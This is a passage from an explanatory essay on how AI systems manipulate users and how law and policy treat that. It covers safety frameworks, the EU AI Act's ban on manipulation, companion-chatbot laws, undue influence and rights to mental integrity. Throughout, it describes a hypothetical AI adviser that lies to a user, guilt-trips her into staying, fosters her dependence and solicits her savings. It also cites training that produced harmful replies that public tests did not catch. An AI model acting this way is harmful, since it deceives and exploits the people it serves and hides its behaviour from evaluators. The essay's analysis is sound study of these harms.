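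Companies also differ in how they treat persuasion in their safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would require stronger precautions. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, to cover models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its original 2023 framework but dropped the category in April 2025, leaving the problem to the Model Spec and its usage policies. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2024 policy that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but said the capability was not yet understood well enough to include. These frameworks are meant for very large harms, so an adviser that slowly made Noor's tastes easier to satisfy would probably not trigger any of them, even if it did the same to many other people.

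The rules are better documented than models' compliance with them. HumanAgencyBench, a set of tests that Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues published in 2025, scored assistants on six kinds of behaviour, including encouraging learning and leaving important decisions to the user. It found low to moderate support for users' agency. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding attempts to manipulate users' values. Companies have since replaced the models tested, but the results show that a model can support people's independence in some ways while undermining it in others.

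Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations. It found that people asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude. They more often asked where candidates stood on an issue. This suggests that few people let Claude decide how they vote, but it doesn't show how Claude's answers affected the people who asked about candidates.

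In the coin-flip trial, Claude swayed the analysts while arguing honestly, and when it wasn't told to take sides, it nearly always made the same choices. An assistant could therefore obey a rule against lying and still make its users' decisions more alike, which the constitution says it should try to avoid.

Outside testers may not be able to find the worst behaviour. Williams and colleagues' models often looked no worse than before training on public tests for flattery and toxic language, because the harmful replies depended on cues that those tests did not contain. The researchers concluded that someone would have to inspect conversations like those used in training, which normally only the developer can do.

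### Could an AI help without influencing anyone?

One objection to all these efforts is that an AI that never influenced anyone would be useless. People use tutors and therapy chatbots because they want to change, and even a weather forecast can lead someone to take an umbrella. Askell and Carlsmith accept this point, writing that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'".

Carroll and colleagues tried to allow good influence with a cautious rule. The AI may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the plans that pass, it picks one for which every alternative that is better by one set of preferences is worse by another. A tutor could pass if the pupil would be glad of the lessons both as she is now and once she is educated.

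The rule fails in Noor's case because it excludes both suggestions, so the adviser has to stay silent. The dramas rate 2 by her present preferences, which is worse than the 5 she would get if the adviser said nothing. The choir rates 6 by her present preferences but only 1 by the preferences she would have if the adviser got her used to the dramas. The rule therefore excludes a harmless suggestion because of preferences she would have only if the adviser manipulated her. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues from such results that caution alone makes the problem trivial, and that designers need some way of judging which changes in preferences are good.

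An adviser can also influence people by staying silent. If Noor has relied on the adviser for two years, its refusal to answer would change her life more than most answers would. And if it always served her current preferences, it could keep her from outgrowing them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends this concern to whole populations, whose values also change over time. It notes that when a system's recommendations feed back into its training data, users become more alike and the system serves them less well.

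One solution is to let people say which changes they want. Noor could ask the adviser to help her learn Portuguese or get over her panic at airports, and it could then influence her a good deal for a purpose she had chosen. She could also tell it to leave her politics alone. Her instructions would add her own view about being changed, which the formal model leaves out.

They would not cover everything, because people often come to love things they would never have asked for. Carroll and colleagues point out that people help one another acceptably without a general theory of whose preferences should count. A friend who thinks Noor would like opera can say so, take her once and see what she thinks. The adviser could do the same, as long as it told her what it was trying to do and gained nothing if she went back.

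## Law on manipulation and mental freedom

A company that profits from changing Noor's tastes can rewrite its own rules for its AI when following them becomes expensive. Law can impose duties that the company can't drop, but lawmakers have to decide which influences to forbid. So far they have mostly considered how much harm an influence does rather than how much freedom it takes away.

### The European Union's ban

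Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited some kinds of manipulation by AI since 2 February 2025. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the main prohibition, Article 5(1)(a), applies only if four conditions all hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
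3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission's first proposal for the Act covered only subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament's amendments led to the addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques.

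The Commission considers a technique manipulative if it is designed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, or objectively aims to. Such a technique typically exploits a bias or a psychological weakness. It doesn't have to be hidden, because the ban also covers influences that people notice but can't resist. A deceptive technique presents false or misleading information.

The European Commission says an AI system's techniques can count as "purposefully" manipulative even if nobody meant it to manipulate, since a system can learn such techniques from its training data or by being rewarded for them in training. The adviser's plea to Noor could therefore count even if its designers never asked for guilt trips. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider took suitable precautions. A chatbot that sometimes makes things up also falls outside the ban in most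 cases.

For the third condition, the Commission borrows a test from consumer law. An authority asks whether the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the group it targets, and does not have to prove that the technique changed anyone's decision. If the AI tailors its manipulation to one person, the authority can consider the effect on that person instead.

The fourth condition, significant harm, excludes the most cases. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and whether it is significant depends on factors such as its severity, its duration and the vulnerability of the victims. In one of the Commission's examples, the ban doesn't apply to a therapy chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because it is unlikely to harm them significantly. The Commission says that the ban exists to protect autonomy, yet this chatbot changes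 people's behaviour by means they can't perceive. If manipulation can wrong people even when it helps them, as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think, the ban is too narrow.

Article 5(1)(b) separately prohibits AI that exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the main prohibition, it requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it doesn't require proof that the victim's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. Extreme poverty counts as such a situation, but loneliness doesn't because it can happen to anyone, so a lonely adult has to rely on the main prohibition. This gap is awkward because lonely people may find it hardest to resist an AI companion that begs them to stay.

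### Applying the ban to Noor

Suppose a company sells Noor's adviser in the EU, and the adviser falsely tells her that her sister is happy to look after their father. Noor moves to Lisbon. Her father, left alone for days, falls and breaks a hip.

The company placed the adviser on the market, so the first condition is met. The second depends on why the adviser said this. If it had learned that such reassurances get users to follow its recommendations, it was using a deceptive technique, whether or not anyone intended that. If it had instead garbled a message from her sister, and the company had warned users about errors and worked to reduce them, the company would have a good defence.

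The third condition is easy to meet, because the lie concerned the fact that mattered most to Noor, and she would have stayed if she had known the truth. The fourth is also met, even though Noor is unhurt, because harm to another person counts. The company could reply that it isn't liable for harm it couldn't reasonably foresee, but the adviser knew that her father was frail and who would have to care for him.

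The plea not to close her account is harder to bring under the ban. It exploits her guilt and may well keep her from leaving, but she loses only a few months' subscription. The European Commission gives two examples of AI companions. One makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour, and can fall under the ban. The other uses human-like features to be more engaging without causing unhealthy attachment, and falls outside the ban. Noor's case is closer to the second unless she has become seriously dependent.

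She might do better under ordinary consumer law, which doesn't require significant harm. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices likely to change a consumer's decisions, including whether to keep or cancel a service.

### Enforcement and amendments

A company that breaches Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the rules for enforcing the ban did not apply for its first eighteen months. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

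The European Commission must review the list of prohibited practices every year. Its first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), found that most of the member states consulted saw no need to change the list, largely because they had little experience of applying it. A Portuguese government summary, digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), adds that no breaches of Article 5 had been reported. The lack of reports is weak evidence that companies were complying, since nobody was yet enforcing the article.

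The review also marked self-help and emotional-support chatbots for monitoring. Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, says this is too little, because these chatbots also fall outside the Act's "high-risk" class and so aren't subject to its stricter duties.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, has since extended Article 5. As Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, have been illegal since 2 December 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the Commission's 2025 guidelines don't cover these bans. The bans protect people from what others make with AI, but don't address how an AI influences its own users.

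### Laws on companion chatbots

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The twelve laws mostly require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI, protect minors, respond to users in crisis and not present their chatbots as licensed professionals.

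California's SB 243 does little for an adult like Noor. The company must tell her the adviser is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Noor already knows it is an AI, and she isn't suicidal. An earlier draft would have restricted rewards designed to keep users engaged, but legislators removed that part before passing the bill.

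California went further for children on 10 September 2026, when the governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. The same package also limits chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

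China's rules on AI companions come closest to forbidding what Noor's adviser did. They took effect on 15 July 2026 (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider may not induce emotional dependence, damage users' real relationships, or manipulate them emotionally into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. This rule would outlaw both the adviser's plea and the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in popular apps.

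| Rule | Status | Main protections for adults | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, General Business Law, Article 47 | In force since November 2025 | Notice that it is an AI, repeated every three hours; a procedure for suicidal users | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Notice where users might be misled; a procedure for suicidal users | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
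| China, interim measures | In force since July 2026 | No induced dependence or emotional manipulation; easy exit | Fines up to RMB 200,000 (about $30,000); orders to stop the service |
| GUARD Act, US Congress | Bill introduced in October 2025 | Regular notices that it is an AI; its main aim is to ban companions for minors | Up to $100,000 |

China's rules protect users from a company's influence, but they also have drawbacks. A provider must intervene when a user shows extreme emotion, and must contact a guardian or emergency contact if the user's life seems to be in danger, so it has to monitor users' states of mind closely. The rules also forbid content that violates "socialist core values", which gives users less access to ideas that the state dislikes.

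What these laws cover depends on how they define a companion. China's rules exclude work assistants and question-answering services, so a company could argue that they don't cover Noor's adviser, even though she loves it. Most of the American laws cover only chatbots with human-like features. Companies have an interest in narrow definitions, and *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that they are trying to write the states' safety rules to exempt some of their key products.

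### Undue influence

English courts have dealt with trust and dependence for much longer. Under the doctrine of undue influence, a court can cancel a person's gift or contract if she made it because someone abused their influence over her. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords explained that a court may infer the abuse if she placed trust and confidence in the other party and the transaction calls for an explanation. The other party must then show that she decided freely, often with evidence that she had independent advice. For some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the law assumes that the influence existed.

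*Allcard v Skinner* (1887) concerned gifts made out of religious devotion. Miss Allcard joined a sisterhood, vowed poverty and obedience, and gave its superior, Miss Skinner, nearly everything she owned. The order's rules discouraged her from seeking outside advice. The judges held that she could have recovered what remained of her property when she left, even though they did not find that Miss Skinner had behaved badly or enriched herself. Most of them decided against Miss Allcard because she had waited about six years to ask for it back.

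Suppose Noor gives half her savings to the company that owns her AI adviser, after the adviser tells her how much it needs support. She has trusted the adviser for years and talked to nobody else about the gift, which is far too large to explain as ordinary gratitude. This looks very like *Allcard*. An AI is not a legal person, so she would have to sue the company. It might object that she trusted the adviser and hardly thought about the company. That defence is weak, because the company built the adviser, controls it and kept the money. But a court would have to extend the doctrine to rule in her favour.

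The doctrine suits cases where dependence develops slowly unusually well, because the court looks at the whole relationship as well as the moment of the gift. It also puts the burden of proof on the party who knows more about how the influence worked. The remedy it encourages is independent advice, which freed Allan Brooks from his delusion.

However, a court can only cancel transactions. It can't give Noor back two years in Lisbon, and it wouldn't normally cancel her contract with an employer who knew nothing about the adviser. Nor does the doctrine excuse crimes. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, after a Replika chatbot encouraged him. The judge accepted that he had become psychotic but still sentenced him to nine years, beginning in hospital. Courts can thus hold a follower responsible for acts that an AI encouraged.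 Fischer and Ravizza's account implies the same when the follower can still respond to reasons.

### Rights over one's own mind

Some lawyers and philosophers think people need a more general right, and the oldest candidate is freedom of thought. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) and Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights both protect it. States may limit how people express their beliefs but may never interfere with thought itself. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, suggested in a 2021 report that the right includes freedom from having one's thoughts impermissibly altered.

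Because this right is absolute, no benefit can justify violating it. Courts therefore have to define a violation narrowly, or ordinary advertising would count as one. A device that rewrote Noor's desires would surely violate the right, but flattery probably wouldn't. Human rights treaties also bind states rather than companies, although states may have a duty to protect people from companies.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights mentions a right to physical and mental integrity. Thomas Douglas, an Oxford philosopher, is one of the main defenders of the right to mental integrity. In 2021, he and Lisa Forsberg described it as a right against significant interference with one's mind without consent. One argument they discuss is that anyone who accepts a right over the body must, to be consistent, accept the case for a similar right over the mind. A surgeon who operates on a patient without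 her consent wrongs her even if the operation goes well. Similarly, a right over the mind would protect Noor from the device even if it made her happier, whereas Article 5 of the AI Act would require significant harm.

The comparison with bodily integrity is less helpful for conversation, because people can live without strangers touching them but can't talk to anyone without affecting that person's mind. A right to mental integrity therefore needs some way to separate interference from ordinary influence. If the right covered only influences that bypass reasoning, it would leave out guilt trips and one-sided facts.

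Cognitive liberty is broader, because it includes the freedom to change one's own mind by technological means as well as the freedom to refuse. It would protect Noor's choice to have her panic at airports removed. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno (2017) proposed it together with rights to mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. The right to psychological continuity would protect people's sense of who they are from changes they haven't agreed to, so it addresses the night Noor's values changed. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. An adviser that only talks to people doesn't act directly on their brain activity or collect information from it.

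Cass Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) defends a right not to be manipulated, which would apply to conversation. He treats manipulation as trickery that fails to respect people's capacity to reflect and choose, and wants the law to begin with the worst cases, such as tricks that take people's money without their real consent. His right would cover the adviser's one-sided facts more naturally than the others do. But it would not cover Noor's dependence on her interpreter, because the company can have her in its power without tricking her.

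### Vagueness, speech and paternalism

Terms such as "significant", "appreciably" and "manipulative" give companies little warning of what is illegal. A company that fears a fine of 7% of its turnover might make its AI avoid any advice that could change someone's life. Fraud and negligence were also vague until courts had decided enough cases, but Article 5 has hardly begun to produce any. The European Commission says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, which protects companies but gives users less protection. Specific rules avoid much of the problem. Anyone can understand a rule that a chatbot must not plead with a user who is trying to leave, although a company can design its chatbot to keep users in other ways.

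In the United States, such laws also have to survive the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction. Courts have not settled how far that protection covers a chatbot's words. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could decide the question.

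The censorship objection is strongest against laws on political persuasion, because a government that can punish manipulative arguments will be tempted to find its opponents' arguments manipulative. It is much weaker against rules on cancelling subscriptions or disclosing who pays for advice. Fraud laws already punish some speech, and few people consider them censorship.

A law against manipulation might also stop adults from choosing influences they want. The European Commission partly answers this by allowing for consent. A language course, for example, may use subliminal techniques if it tells learners about them and lets them choose freely. In *Allcard*, Lord Justice Lindley thought the law should save people from being victimised by others, but not from their own folly. On that principle, Noor may give her savings to anyone she likes, but the company may not cultivate her devotion to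 get them. Adam's Law is harder to defend in this way, because the protections Eichen and Leong describe would apply to adults whenever a company doesn't determine its users' ages.

### Proving that an AI changed a choice

Even a clear law fails if nobody can prove a breach. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. In the second petition experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI caused about 47.5% of the signatures among the people it tried to persuade, assuming it put nobody off signing. Because that is just under half, no signer without other evidence could prove that the AI changed her decision, even though it certainly changed many signers' decisions.

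In the coin-flip trial, by contrast, the agent had caused at least 72 of every 86 choices of method that matched its preference, so an analyst who sued could show an 84% chance that it had determined a particular choice. An individual's ability to win may thus depend on whether the AI's influence was slightly above or below a threshold, which has little to do with how badly the AI behaved.

A regulator can avoid this problem by judging the technique instead of the individual choice, as the EU does. It could require a company to show a plea to a random selection of departing users and a plain farewell to the rest, then compare how many stay. Companies often already run such tests to increase revenue. The results would show whether the plea makes more users stay, but not whether staying harmed anyone.

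Dependence that develops slowly is harder to detect. The European Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up over time, but an investigator still has to connect it to particular techniques. Reminders based on session length don't detect it. If Noor talks to her AI adviser for ten minutes each morning, she will never reach New York's three-hour threshold or China's two-hour one, even if after two years she can no longer decide anything without it. Yearly checks on long-term users might detect more by asking whether they still see friends or can do their work unaided, but the company would have to collect a lot of private information.

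### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Under the proposed compact, people should be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good.

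The Compact is still a proposal and has no agreed text or penalties. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek agreement abroad before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home.

Burnham's main concern is AI that improves itself without human direction. The human ability to step in would matter a great deal to anyone living under a superintelligence that nobody could otherwise overrule, but it would do less for Noor. An adviser that always obeyed its company would be under human control, but the company could still use it to flatter her, keep her from leaving or cut off her interpreter. To make her own choices safer, the independent experts would have to examine what the adviser does to its users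 as well as whether its makers can switch it off.
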